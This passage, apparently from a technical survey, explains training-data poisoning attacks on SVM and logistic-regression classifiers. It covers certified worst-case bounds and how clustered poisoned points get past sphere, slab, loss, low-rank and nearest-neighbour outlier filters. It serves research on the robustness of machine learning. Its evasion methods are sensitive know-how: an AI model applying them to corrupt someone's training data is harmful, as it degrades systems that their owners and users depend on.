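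Besides controlling the label, the attacker must produce a real object with the calculated features, as Biggio and colleagues point out. This is simple for an image, where the features are the pixels, but harder for an email, because the filter may process the text in ways that are difficult to reverse.

### Flipped labels as a baseline

Because the search starts from a copy with a flipped label, random label flips are the natural comparison. An attacker can also choose which labels to flip. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who can change up to L labels in an existing training set and nothing else. Finding the best L labels is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large datasets, and they developed four approximate methods instead. One treats the labels as adjustable numbers, follows a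 gradient obtained from the same support-vector conditions and then rounds the result to whole flips. Another builds up groups of flips that do more damage together.

The tests used two artificial datasets with 200 training points each, flipping 20 labels. The chosen flips generally raised the error more than random ones, even though the random baseline was the best of ten attempts. In one case, the error of an SVM with a curved boundary rose from 2.5% to 21.75%. Flipping 10% of the labels is a stronger attack than adding 10% new points, because each flip removes a correct example as well as adding a wrong one.

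Statisticians had shown that certain kernels limit how far a small disturbance of the training data can change an SVM, and had recommended them for robustness. In the same experiments, Xiao and colleagues found that these kernels did not help against label flips. The guarantee concerns attackers who push points far away, but flipping labels doesn't move any points. A curved boundary may even be easier to distort than a straight one.

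Careful optimisation may not be worth the extra computation against linear classifiers. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) compared the 2012 gradient attack with random flips and with a simple heuristic that places wrongly labelled points where the other class is most crowded. The heuristic builds each attack point as a weighted mixture of existing examples, so for MNIST it adjusts about 15 numbers instead of 784 pixels. It never retrains the target model and doesn't need the owner's training data. With 400 clean training images, it damaged an SVM about as much as the gradient attack did, and sometimes more when C was 100. It was also much faster. The table shows the time each method took to generate enough points to make up 20% of the training set. For logistic regression, the gradient attack is a later adaptation of the SVM version.

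| Target model | Images | Gradient attack | Heuristic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVM | MNIST | 123–168 s | 11 s |
| logistic regression | MNIST | 261–460 s | 11 s |
| SVM | CIFAR-10 | 40–116 s | 6–7 s |
| logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 6,386–17,789 s | 7–9 s |

An attacker who controls a fifth of the training data does not need to place each point precisely. Exact position matters most when the attacker has only one point, so the comparison is weak evidence about that case.

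Both attacks did more damage at C = 100 than at C = 1. In the formula for w, C is the largest weight that a training point can have, and misclassified points always receive it. On data that are easy to separate, the genuine points may need only small weights, so raising C mainly increases the influence of the poison, which may explain the greater damage.

### From one point to the whole training set

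Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, turned the attack into a general framework. Their attacker starts from the original data D₀ and chooses altered data D to minimise

R_A(θ̂_D) + E_A(D, D₀),

where θ̂_D is the model that the owner trains on D. The risk R_A is low when the model does what the attacker wants, and the effort E_A measures how much the attacker has changed. If R_A is the negative of the validation loss and the only permitted change is one added point, at no cost in effort, the problem becomes the one that Biggio and colleagues tried to solve. Mei and Zhu replace the training problem with the conditions that hold at its optimum and differentiate those conditions, as in the derivation above. The method requires a convex training loss, which has no separate local minima, and data that can change continuously.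 It adjusts all the points together, where the 2012 attack handled them one at a time.

Their own experiments steer the model towards a chosen set of parameters instead of raising its error in general. In one, the attacker alters the measurements of 1,600 wines so that an SVM predicts quality from alcohol alone. The optimised attack needed an effort of 370, against 515 for a simple method that changed each wine's measurements just enough to fit the attacker's model.

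In another experiment, whether the attacker concentrates on a single point depends on how effort is measured. The data are the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to them falls by 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to make it flat. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack alters nearly every year, with the largest changes, of about 5 days, at either end of the century. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters only the final year, which by simple arithmetic means adding roughly 170 frozen days. Mei and Zhu suggest that an owner who expects the second kind of attack should have people inspect the most extreme records. This inspection would probably miss changes of a few days spread over a century.

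Koh and Liang derived the same gradient using influence functions, which statisticians have used since the 1970s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted for slightly more. The estimate is −H⁻¹ times the slope of that point's loss. Moving a point amounts to reducing the weight of the old version and increasing the weight of the new one, which leads to the mixed-derivative formula. Koh and Liang describe the resulting attack as mathematically equivalent to the ones from 2012 and 2015.

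They also made the calculation practical for larger models. With n training points and p parameters, building and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is too many when p is in the millions. The attacker needs only the product of H⁻¹ and the slope of the validation loss, which an iterative method can approximate without building H. The attacker can then reuse that product for every training point. Back-gradient methods extended the approach to neural networks. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes them as a way to avoid solving the training problem explicitly.

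Koh and Liang tested their version on a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. They took Inception, a pretrained image network, and retrained only its top layer on 1,800 images. The classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. For each of those 591, they looked for a change to one training image, too small to see, that would make the retrained model misclassify the test image. They succeeded for 335 (57%). Altering two training images per target raised the success rate to 77%, and altering ten worked for all but one target.

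These attacks are targeted, and each uses its own altered training set, so the 57% is not a test error and cannot be compared with the 15–20% on digits. Koh and Liang also attacked 30 photographs of the same dog at once, and changing one training image flipped the classifier's answer on 16 of them.

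## Bounding the worst attack on image and text classifiers

A published attack gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, so an owner who wants to judge a filter needs a limit that no attack of a given size can exceed. In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues showed how to approximate this limit for an owner who removes outliers and then trains by minimising a convex loss. The calculation also produces a set of poisoned points, so the owner can compare the limit with the damage from an actual attack. With an ideal filter, their attacks raised the error on two image datasets to no more than 4%, even with 30 added points per 100 clean ones. On a set of film reviews, three added points per 100 raised the error from 12% to 23%.

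### The sphere and slab filters

The owner uses two filters, both based on the average of each class. Write μ₊ and μ₋ for the two averages and μ_y for the average of the class that a point's label y names. A point x passes if

sphere: ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

slab: |(x − μ_y) · (μ₊ − μ₋)| ≤ s_y.

The sphere filter measures the straight-line distance from a point to its own class average. The slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two class averages. The thresholds r_y and s_y may differ between classes.

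The sphere filter alone is weak when the data have many features. Suppose each input has 784 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.36. A typical genuine point then lies about 10 from its class average, because small deviations in 784 directions add up, but it deviates by only about 0.36 in any single direction. The owner has to set the radius above 10 to keep the genuine data, so an attacker can use that whole distance in the one direction that separates the classes. If the averages are 3 apart, a point labelled "+" can lie 7 beyond the "−" average and still pass. The slab filter blocks such points. When Koh and colleagues left it out, an attack with 1% added data raised the error on handwritten 1s and 7s to 4%. With the filter, the attack had no appreciable effect on those digits.

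The feasible set F contains the points that pass both filters and are possible inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The first version of the analysis assumes an oracle defence, so F stays fixed whatever the attacker adds.

### Replacing the bilevel problem

Write L(θ; D) for the average loss of a model θ on a dataset D. Steinhardt and colleagues bound the test loss of the trained model θ̂ in four steps:

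1. If the clean training set is large and comes from the same source as the test examples, the two losses are close: L_test(θ̂) ≈ L(θ̂; D_c).
2. A loss is never negative, so counting the poisoned points as well can only raise the total: L(θ̂; D_c) ≤ L(θ̂; D_c) + ε L(θ̂; D_p).
3. The right-hand side is the quantity that the owner minimises in training, apart from a constant factor. Under the strongest attack, it equals M = max_{D_p ⊆ F} min_θ [L(θ; D_c) + ε L(θ; D_p)].
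4. Reversing the order of the maximum and the minimum can only raise the value: M ≤ min_θ max_{D_p ⊆ F} [L(θ; D_c) + ε L(θ; D_p)].

The third step removes the main difficulty of the bilevel problem, which is calculating how the trained model changes each time a poisoned point moves. The attacker now maximizes the same combined loss that the learner minimizes, so that calculation is no longer needed.

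The fourth step changes who moves first. In M, the attacker commits to the poison and the owner fits a model to it. After the swap, the owner commits to a model and the attacker picks the poison that suits it worst. Moving second can't hurt the attacker, so the new value is at least as high. It is also much easier to calculate, because against a fixed model every poisoned point should go to the same place, the feasible point with the highest loss. The expression to minimise becomes

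U(θ) = L(θ; D_c) + ε · max_{(x,y) ∈ F} ℓ(θ; x, y),

or the clean loss plus ε times the worst feasible loss.

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data, the highest loss it gives any feasible point is 2, and ε is 0.03. Then U = 0.03 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.09. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so with an average loss of 0.09, at most 9% of examples are misclassified. The limit holds even if the owner ends up with a different model. Every θ gives a valid limit, and minimising U finds the lowest one. A looser filter that let through a point with a loss of 20 would raise this model's limit to 0.63.

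### How loose the bound can be

A one-parameter classifier shows where the slack comes from. Half the clean inputs are at +1 with the label "+" and half are at −1 with the label "−". The classifier returns the sign of θx and trains with the hinge loss. An oracle filter of radius 4 lets a "+" point lie as far left as −3, where its loss is 1 + 3θ for any positive θ. With ε = 0.03, the bound works out as follows:

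| θ | Clean loss | Worst feasible loss | U(θ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.165 |

The lowest value is 0.12, at θ = 1. If an attacker places all the poison at −3 with the label "+", the owner's best fit to the mixture is θ = 1, with a total loss of exactly 0.12. But this classifier still labels every clean input correctly. All of the 0.12 is loss on the poisoned points, which entered the sum in the second step.

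With a filter of radius 20, the bound rises to 0.60, though no permitted attack can cause a single error, because the clean points still pull θ to the right more strongly than the poison pulls it to the left. The poison can outweigh them only when the radius exceeds about 34.3. At radius 40, an attacker can place the poison at −39, which makes θ slightly negative and reverses the classifier's answer on every clean input. The bound is then 1.03. A low bound therefore rules out serious damage, subject to the approximations, but serious damage may be impossible even when the bound is high.

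### One search for the limit and the attack

To find the lowest U, Steinhardt and colleagues alternate between the two sides:

1. Start with a model, such as θ = 0.
2. Find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model.
3. Calculate U(θ) from that loss, and keep the lowest value found so far.
4. Add the point to the candidate attack.
5. Move the model a short way in the direction that lowers the clean loss plus ε times the loss on the new point.
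6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the attack contains εn points.

The model's parameters stay inside a ball of fixed radius, which replaces the usual penalty on large parameters. Finding the worst point in step 2 is simple for a linear classifier. With the sphere filter alone, the attacker starts at a class average and moves the full distance r_y straight towards the wrong side of the boundary. The loss there is 1 − yθ·μ_y + r_y‖θ‖. The attacker calculates this for both labels and takes the larger. With the slab filter added, the search becomes a small convex optimisation problem. Unlike the 2012 attack on support vector machines, this attack doesn't require retraining the model each time the attacker moves a point.

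The points collected in step 4 form a good attack because of a result from online learning, the study of algorithms that update a model after each new example. In round t, the model faces the loss

f_t(θ) = L(θ; D_c) + ε ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t).

Averaging f_t over all εn rounds gives L(θ; D_c) + ε L(θ; D_p), the total that the owner will minimise after the attack. Call its minimum A. The collected points are one permitted attack, so A cannot exceed M, the value for the strongest attack. M in turn cannot exceed U*, the lowest bound found in step 3. Together,

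A ≤ M ≤ U*.

The model's regret is its total loss over all the rounds minus that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. In each round, the loss f_t under the current model equals U, so the average over the rounds is at least U*. The best single model would have averaged A. The gap between U* and A is therefore at most the regret divided by the number of rounds, and standard online methods make this ratio shrink as the rounds accumulate. If A and U* are close, the owner knows that the attack is nearly as strong as possible on this measure and that the bound on M is nearly exact.

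A conference referee for the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues at first doubted that points gathered before the search had settled could give a valid lower bound, but accepted this after reading the authors' reply. The bound is valid because the owner's best loss on any permitted set cannot exceed the maximum over all permitted sets. However, A and U* refer to the combined loss, so they can match even when the attack does no harm to clean inputs. This happens in the one-parameter example, where they agree exactly at radius 20.

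### Where the assumptions can fail

The limit is approximate because the derivation relies on two assumptions about the data. One is that the clean training loss is close to the test loss, even for the model that the owner learns from poisoned data. This is most plausible when the examples far outnumber the features. In the follow-up paper, Koh and colleagues list the sizes of the four datasets that both papers use:

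| Dataset | Task | Clean training examples | Features | Test error without poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-1-7 | handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% |
| Dogfish | dog or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% |
| Enron | spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% |
| IMDB | positive or negative film review | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% |

Only MNIST-1-7 has many more examples than features. Koh and colleagues note that an attacker on Dogfish may be able to exploit overfitting, in which the model fits patterns in the training set that do not recur in new data. The model's test loss can then rise well above its clean training loss, so a bound on the training loss is a weaker guide to the test loss. The assumption that the two losses are close also limits the method to indiscriminate attacks. An attack aimed only at reviews of one film may succeed while the average loss on all reviews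 stays low.

The other assumption is that genuine outliers have little effect on the model. The derivation treats the owner as training on all of D_c, but the filter also removes some clean points. If it removed most of the 7s written with a crossbar, for example, the trained model might fail on such digits at test time, and the bound would miss the extra errors. With an oracle filter, the owner can at least see in advance which clean points will be removed. When the filter depends on the training data, an attacker may be able to place poison so that the filter removes especially useful clean points. Koh and colleagues left that possibility out of their analysis as well, and acknowledged that the omission favours the defender.

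Another referee asked for more discussion of the assumption that the attacker uses only feasible points. With an oracle filter, this assumption does not weaken the attack, because the owner removes any infeasible point before it can affect the model. But if the filter is fitted to the mixture, a point can shift the class averages before the owner removes it.

### Results with an oracle filter

The image experiments used linear support vector machines trained on points that passed both the sphere and slab filters. The Dogfish features come from a pretrained network, as in Koh and Liang's experiment. At ε = 0.3, the attacker could add about 3,900 digits to MNIST-1-7 or 540 images to Dogfish. Test error stayed at or below 4% on both datasets. The certified limits were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish, so even an attack that the search missed could not do much more damage, provided the approximations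 hold. Such a limit is a far stronger result than the failure of a particular attack, though it depends on the oracle.

In the text datasets, every feature of an added point must be a whole-number word count. Steinhardt and colleagues first allowed fractional counts and then rounded them at random, so that a count of 0.3 had a 30% chance of becoming 1 and otherwise became 0. Rounding keeps the average count the same but moves the points farther from the class average. For example, the square of 0.5 is 0.25, but after rounding, the square is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it averages 0.5. Over thousands of words, the added distance can push a point outside the sphere, so the researchers designed the attack for a smaller sphere than the one the owner would use.

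Even with this handicap, 750 added reviews raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 23%. Koh and colleagues later pointed out that the tighter sphere reduced the attacker's options, and their own attack reached 29% with the same number of reviews. The 23% was a measured test error, so it doesn't depend on the assumptions behind the upper limit. The same filters thus protected two datasets well but IMDB much less. Steinhardt and colleagues suggested that the number of features and the separation of the classes might matter, and later researchers studied the differences more closely.

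### Filters fitted to the poisoned data

Steinhardt and colleagues extended the method to filters that compute their class averages from the poisoned data, so the attacker chooses points that both damage the model and move the filter. At ε = 0.3, the error reached 22% on Dogfish and 40% on MNIST-1-7. The MNIST-1-7 classifier was not far from guessing, although that dataset had seemed the safer of the two under the oracle filter.

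How far the averages move depends heavily on the share of poison. If an attacker adds 15 points to a class of 500 clean points, all in the same direction and at a distance of 10 from the class average, the average moves by 15 × 10 / 515 = 0.29. With 150 added points, it moves by 150 × 10 / 650 = 2.3. This shifts the centre of the sphere towards the poison, so the added points end up only 7.7 from the measured average.

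The slab filter is more vulnerable, because moving an average also turns the line along which the filter measures distance. Suppose the clean averages are 3 apart on a horizontal line, with "−" on the left and "+" on the right. The attacker places the added "+" points 10 from the clean "+" average, partly to the left and partly upwards. The measured "+" average moves in the same direction, which tilts the line between the two measured averages. At one angle of placement, the line from the measured "+" average to the added points is exactly perpendicular to the tilted line, and the slab filter gives those points a score of zero, the same as a point at the centre of their class.

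| Added "+" points, each at distance 10 | Shift of the "+" average | Leftward displacement that the slab filter misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 (3% of the class) | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 150 (30% of the class) | 2.3 | 7.7 |

With 15 points, the poison remains on the "+" side of the midpoint between the clean averages, but with 150 it lies 4.7 to the left of the clean "−" average and still gets a perfect score. A slab filter based on the true averages would measure a displacement of 7.7 along the line and could easily reject it. The upward displacement may be irrelevant to the classification, so the attacker can use a direction to which the owner's model hardly needs to respond.

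Coordinating the points in this way takes a purpose-built search. Steinhardt and colleagues used semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, and raised the MNIST-1-7 error by 39 percentage points. With the same 30% budget on the same digits, Koh and colleagues' gradient attack raised the error by only 1.1 points when they calculated the filter once from the clean data, and by 7.5 points when they updated the filter as the poisoned points moved. An owner who had tested the filter with either version of the gradient attack would have badly underestimated how much an attacker could raise the error.

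At ε = 0.03, the oracle is a reasonable approximation when the clean classes are compact. Koh and colleagues found that updating the filter during the attack raised the error on Enron by only a few percentage points at that budget. The 40% result matters most to an owner who collects data from the public and can't be sure the attacker's share will stay small.

### What the owner needs for a certificate

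The calculation requires the clean training data, D_c. An owner who suspects that a dataset is already poisoned can't separate D_c from the poisoned data, D_p, so the method can't certify a model trained on the mixture. Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to assess designs before deployment. A company that plans to retrain on user reviews could first collect a verified sample, calculate the limit for several filters and attacker budgets, and use the results to choose a filter. The certificate would cover the later system only if its genuine data resembled the verified sample and the attacker stayed within the assumed budget.

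The results are also specific to the model tested. The first referee warned that another classifier might resist the attack that raised the error on IMDB to 23%, and that a dataset isn't safe just because an attack on one classifier is weak. The upper limit partly addresses the second objection because it covers every feasible attack on the chosen learner, but it doesn't apply if the owner changes the features, the loss or the filter.

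The method does not cover neural networks because their training losses are not convex. The swap in the fourth step still gives an upper bound in principle, but a search for the lowest U may stop at a poor local minimum, and the attack it collects may fall far short of the bound. The third step also assumes that the owner finds the model with the lowest training loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes later work that instead certifies training pipelines with mixed-integer programming and with interval bounds, which track a range of possible values through a calculation.

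Finding the exact damage of the worst attack is hard even for a convex learner. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) tried to solve the attacker's problem without replacing the clean loss by the combined loss. Their attacker chooses the features of the added points, each between 0 and 1, but not their labels. The owner trains on all the data without filtering it. They ran four versions of the optimisation problem on eight small and medium-sized datasets, with four poison budgets from 5% to 20%. None of these 128 runs, each lasting up to an hour, proved that it had found the strongest attack.

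The uncertainty about the worst attack varied widely between datasets. On a set of breast-cancer biopsies with 5% added data, the best attack found raised the total clean loss to about 45.6, and the lowest upper bound the solver reported was 73.8, so the true worst case could be up to 62% higher than that attack. On spam data, the gap between the best attack and the upper bound was 6%.

Finding a damaging attack took far less time. A local search with five starting points took less than a second on average for seven of the eight datasets, and the attack it found on a banknote dataset at a budget of 20% reduced accuracy by 29 percentage points. The spam results also show why a limit on loss may be a poor guide to additional errors. Between budgets of 5% and 20%, the clean loss that Costa and colleagues measured rose from about 908 to 998, while the drop in accuracy stayed at 26 to 27 points.

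## Coordinated points that pass five outlier filters

Besides the sphere and slab filters, another common filter discards the points that the trained model fits worst. On the Enron spam data, it limited even an improved version of Steinhardt and colleagues' attack to a 10% error. In work first posted in 2018 and published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2022, Koh and colleagues looked for poisoned points that could pass any of five filters. These filters had defeated all the existing attacks they tested. With three added points per 100 clean ones, the new attacks raised the test error of a linear support vector machine (SVM) from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews, whichever of the five filters the owner used.

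### How each filter scores a point

In these tests the owner fits the filter to the mixture of clean and poisoned data and discards the 5% of each class with the highest scores. The filters differ in what they measure:

| Filter | Which points get a high score | How the attacker gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sphere | those far from their class average | keeps every point inside the sphere |
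| slab | those far from their class average along the line between the averages | keeps every point inside the slab |
| training loss | those that a model trained on all the data fits badly | clusters the points, or picks points that the poisoned model will fit well |
| low-rank projection | those that lie mostly outside the main directions of the data | clusters the points so that they create a main direction |
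| nearest neighbours | those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | clusters the points |

At this budget, the added points barely move the averages of compact classes, so the attacker can treat the sphere and slab filters as fixed and search among the points that pass both. The other three filters depend on details of the data that a small group of points can change.

The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to fool. Suppose there are 1,000 clean points, most of them about 1 unit from their fifth-nearest neighbour. A lone poisoned point 10 units from all the clean data has a score, the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, of at least 10, so the owner discards it. If the attacker instead puts 30 points there (six would be enough), all within 0.1 units of one another, each point's fifth-nearest neighbour is another poisoned point at most 0.1 units away, and the poisoned points score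 lower than almost any clean point.

An owner could respond by measuring the distance to the thirtieth-nearest neighbour. Each of the 30 points has only 29 others in its cluster, so its score would return to about 10. But the owner would have to guess the cluster's size, which could be as large as 124 messages on Enron or 750 reviews on IMDB. The filter might then discard groups of genuine points smaller than the guessed size. Koh and colleagues tested only the fifth neighbour.

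The low-rank filter finds the few directions that account for most of the data's total squared length, and scores each point by how much of it lies outside them. Suppose the 1,000 clean points each have a squared length of 100, spread evenly over 50 perpendicular directions, so that each direction accounts for 2,000. If 30 poisoned points of the same length each lie along a separate new direction, each new direction accounts for only 100, so the filter leaves it out and the poisoned points get high scores. If all 30 lie along the same new direction, it accounts for 3,000, more than any of the original 50, so the filter includes it and the poisoned points score zero.

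The loss filter can go wrong in the same way. In the one-parameter classifier used above, the clean inputs are at +1 with the label "+" and at −1 with the label "−". One poisoned point at −40 with the label "+" leaves the best θ at 1. Its loss is 41, so the owner easily finds it. With 30 such points among 1,000 clean ones, the best θ becomes −0.025. The poisoned points now have a loss of zero and every clean point has a loss of 1.025, so the owner discards only clean points. A sphere filter would catch points at −40, so the attacker has to limit where the cluster goes as well as cluster the points.

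### Why two locations are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker can cluster the poisoned points at two locations, one for each label, and still produce any model that spread-out points could produce, without using more points. The owner must train a two-class SVM or logistic regression, with a penalty on large parameters, on the points inside a fixed feasible set. The permitted inputs for each label must also form a convex set, meaning that any point on the straight line between two permitted inputs is permitted too.

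The proof uses the fact that the gradients of the loss, including the penalty's, sum to zero when training has finished. Poisoned points affect this condition only through the sum of their gradients, so a different set with the same sum leads to the same model.

For an SVM, a "+" point x that is misclassified or inside the margin contributes a gradient of −x. For example, three such points at (−1, 2), (−3, 0) and (−2, 4) contribute a total of (6, −6). Three copies of their average, (−2, 2), contribute the same total. The average passes the filter because the set of points that pass is convex, and it is still misclassified or inside the margin because an SVM's score is linear. Points beyond the margin contribute nothing, so the attacker can drop them and replace the remaining "+" points with copies of their average, then do the same for the "−" points. A point exactly on the margin may contribute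 only part of its gradient, so the exact solution can require a fractional number of copies.

In logistic regression, badly fitted points contribute more than well-fitted ones, so the attacker has to merge points with a weighted average. The proof also has to show that the merged point never needs more copies than the points it replaces. By a similar argument, an SVM with k classes needs at most k(k − 1) locations, or 90 for the ten digits.

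The five filters only partly meet the theorem's conditions. The sphere, slab, loss and low-rank filters each allow a convex set of points. The nearest-neighbour filter does not, but any tight cluster passes it. All five filters also change when the poison changes, whereas the theorem assumes that the set of allowed points is fixed. Koh and colleagues argue that this change usually helps the clustered points, as in the examples above, but they do not prove it.

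Text data break the convexity condition because word counts must be whole numbers. Koh and colleagues rounded fractional counts at random, as in the 2017 attack, but they kept the expected squared distance after rounding within the limit instead of aiming at a smaller sphere. The expected square of a rounded count changes linearly between whole numbers, so a standard linear program can handle the constraint. The program also tends to produce counts that are already close to whole numbers.

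Koh and colleagues say that an attacker who uses only two locations can add a little random noise to each copy of a point, so that the owner can't remove the copies by deleting exact duplicates. The copies still stay close together. In the 784-feature example used earlier for the sphere filter, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every feature would put two copies about 0.4 apart, while two genuine points are typically about 14 apart.

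Noise can keep poisoned points from being exact repeats, but an owner could also look for points that are suspiciously close together. This would also remove some genuine data, such as newsletters and form letters. In text data, rounding already acts as noise, and it can scatter the points so widely that other filters catch them. To counter this, the researchers made two or three exact copies of each rounded point. An owner who deleted duplicates would then remove half to two-thirds of the poison. None of the five filters deletes duplicates, so the experiments do not show how much damage would remain.

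### Moving two points along the gradient

The influence attack is the most direct of the three attacks that Koh and colleagues developed. It follows the gradient of the test loss through the trained model, as the 2012 attack on SVMs did. After each step, it moves any point that has left the sphere or slab to the nearest permitted position, then retrains the model.

The two-point theorem greatly reduces the computation this search needs. On Enron, an attacker who moved all 124 messages separately would need 124 gradients and 124 corrections per step. Using one location for each label reduces this to two of each. The attacker fixes the labels in advance and gives the rarer class the larger share of the poison.

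Clustering also helped the attack get past the filters. When the researchers let the points move separately, the loss and low-rank filters removed many of them, and the error under those filters did not rise above 11%. The clustered attack raised the error to 18.3% against the best of the five filters.

The search remains slow and can still stop at a poor local maximum. It also cannot require the poisoned points to have a low loss after training, because the final model is unknown while the search is still changing the points.

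### Choosing the wrong model first

The other two attacks first choose a bad model, which the researchers call decoy parameters, and then look for poisoned points that would lead the owner's training to produce it. Because the target model is fixed, the attacker no longer has to recalculate how training would respond each time a point moves slightly.

A useful decoy must make many mistakes on the test data but still fit the clean training data fairly well. If it fits the clean data badly, some other model will have a lower loss on the mixture, and the owner will end up with that one. The attacker looks for a compromise as follows:

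1. Train a model on the clean data.
2. Find test examples with a high loss under this model, flip their labels and add several copies of each to the clean data.
3. Train again on the enlarged set, and keep the resulting parameters as a decoy.

The flipped examples train the second model to make mistakes. They raise its loss on the clean data only slightly, because the first model fitted their correct labels badly and so tends to fit the flipped labels well. If there are 4,000 clean examples and 400 flipped ones, and the first model's average loss on the flipped labels is 0.5, the second model's average loss on the clean data can exceed the first model's by at most about 400 × 0.5 / 4,000 = 0.05.

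The attacker can generate many decoys by varying the loss threshold and the number of copies. For Enron, the researchers generated 99 decoys and removed any that had a lower test error and a higher training loss than another decoy. They tried the remaining 48 and kept the most damaging result.

The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, then looks for poison that makes the decoy the best fit. The gradients of the clean and poisoned data, together with the gradient of the penalty, have to cancel at the decoy. For an SVM with one poisoned location per label, this means

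g − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋ + λθ_decoy = 0.

Here g is the average gradient of the clean data at the decoy, x₊ and x₋ are the two poisoned locations, and ε₊ and ε₋ are their shares of the budget, which add up to ε. The last term comes from the penalty on large parameters. Both locations must be on or inside the margin, because points outside it contribute no gradient.

In the one-parameter classifier, which has no penalty, the average clean gradient is −1 at any decoy slightly below zero. When ε = 0.03, poison at −X with the label "+" can contribute at most 0.03X toward canceling it. At X = 20 that is 0.6, which is too little, so no such decoy is reachable. At X = 40 it is 1.2, which is enough, and the owner learns θ = −0.025. The attacker can therefore use the condition to check whether a particular decoy is reachable under a given filter.

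With several thousand features, the attacker minimises the squared length of the left-hand side instead of requiring it to be zero. Once the split between ε₊ and ε₋ is fixed, the problem is convex and can be solved quickly and reliably, so the researchers tried seven splits for each decoy. Poison that fell short of an ambitious decoy sometimes did more damage than poison that exactly reached a modest one.

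Decoys also help the attacker get points past the loss filter. If the attack works, the owner's model will be close to the decoy, so the attacker can calculate each point's loss under the decoy and reject points whose loss is too high.

The min-max attack adds the same requirement to the 2017 method, which repeatedly picks the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model. At a small budget, the 2017 method can pick points that no good model will fit. The loss filter may then remove them, and even if they stay, the owner may do best to fit the clean data and accept a high loss on the poison. This happened in the one-parameter example with a filter of radius 20, where the poison raised the combined loss but caused no errors. The min-max attack considers only points with a loss of at most 0.25 under the decoy, and picks the one with the highest loss under the current model.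 Fitting such points moves the model towards the decoy. This change raised the attack's result on Enron from 10.0% to 23.7%.

### Results on spam and film reviews

Koh and colleagues ran each attack against the five filters separately and reported the lowest of the five errors. A result of 23.7% means that the error was at least 23.7% whichever filter the owner chose. The table gives the results on Enron with 3% added data. In the third column, the attacker used the clean training data instead of the test data.

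| Attack | Error, test data known | Error, test data unknown | Time to reach 17% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 16.5% | 27 seconds |
| min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes |

The influence attack was the slowest even though it was the only one to use a graphics processor. It could not handle the 89,527 features of the IMDB film reviews, so the 29% error there comes from the faster attacks. On Enron, 124 poisoned messages caused about 215 additional mistakes on the 1,035 test messages.

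The third column is the fairer measure of an indiscriminate attack. In this setting, the influence attack loses nearly half its added error because it optimises directly for the test messages, while the min-max attack keeps more than three-quarters of its added error. A separate validation set from the same source would probably help the attacker more than reusing the training data did, but less than knowing the test set.

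The owner in these experiments used one filter at a time and removed a fixed share of each class. The researchers designed the attacks to pass all five filters but did not report what happens when an owner applies several in sequence. The fixed share also limits how much poison any filter can remove. If 1,000 clean points are split equally between two classes and the attacker gives all 30 poisoned points the same label, the poison makes up 5.7% of that class, so even a perfect filter that discards 5% would leave a few poisoned points.

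Control over the inputs mattered much more than control over the labels. Against the sphere filter alone, an attacker who could only copy test examples and flip their labels raised the error on Enron by 2 percentage points with 3% poisoned data. The three new attacks raised it by 15 to 21 percentage points against all five filters.

The min-max attack extends easily to more than two classes because it chooses each point's label as it adds the point. With ten classes, the other two attacks would have to try different ways to divide the budget among up to 90 locations. On all ten MNIST digits, the min-max attack raised a linear classifier's error on clean test images from 7.5% to 15.2% against the sphere filter and to 13.7% against the loss filter.

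### When the attacker misjudges the training

The owner can also interfere with the attack by training differently from what the attacker expects. Koh and colleagues designed poison for one strength of the penalty on large parameters, λ = 0.09, and then tested it on models trained with values from 0.009 to 0.9. In the attack against the sphere filter, the error generally rose as the penalty increased, even though a stronger penalty limits the influence of any single point. A heavily penalised model has trouble fitting both the clean data and the poison, so it makes more errors on the clean data.

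Under a weaker penalty, error fell below 10% for the influence attack but still reached 22% for the min-max attack. The researchers concluded that their attacks do not rely on overfitting, because if they did, a stronger penalty should have helped the owner. They contrast this with image-recognition experiments by Demontis and colleagues (2019), in which poisoning worked better under a weak penalty. Those experiments used as few as 500 training images and no filter. The 2012 attack on SVMs was tested under similar conditions, with 100 images of 784 pixels each, so advice about the penalty may not carry over from small datasets to large ones.

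The researchers also changed the training procedure, in one test stopping after a single pass through the data instead of finding the exact best fit, and in another using logistic regression. All three attacks still worked against four of the filters. The loss filter greatly reduced the damage, because points chosen to have a low loss under one model may have a higher loss under another. Changing the model's penalty could also make that filter more effective. An attacker can prepare for such changes by requiring a lower loss from the start, and an owner who relies on an unexpected training procedure has to keep it secret.

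### Comparison with test-time perturbations

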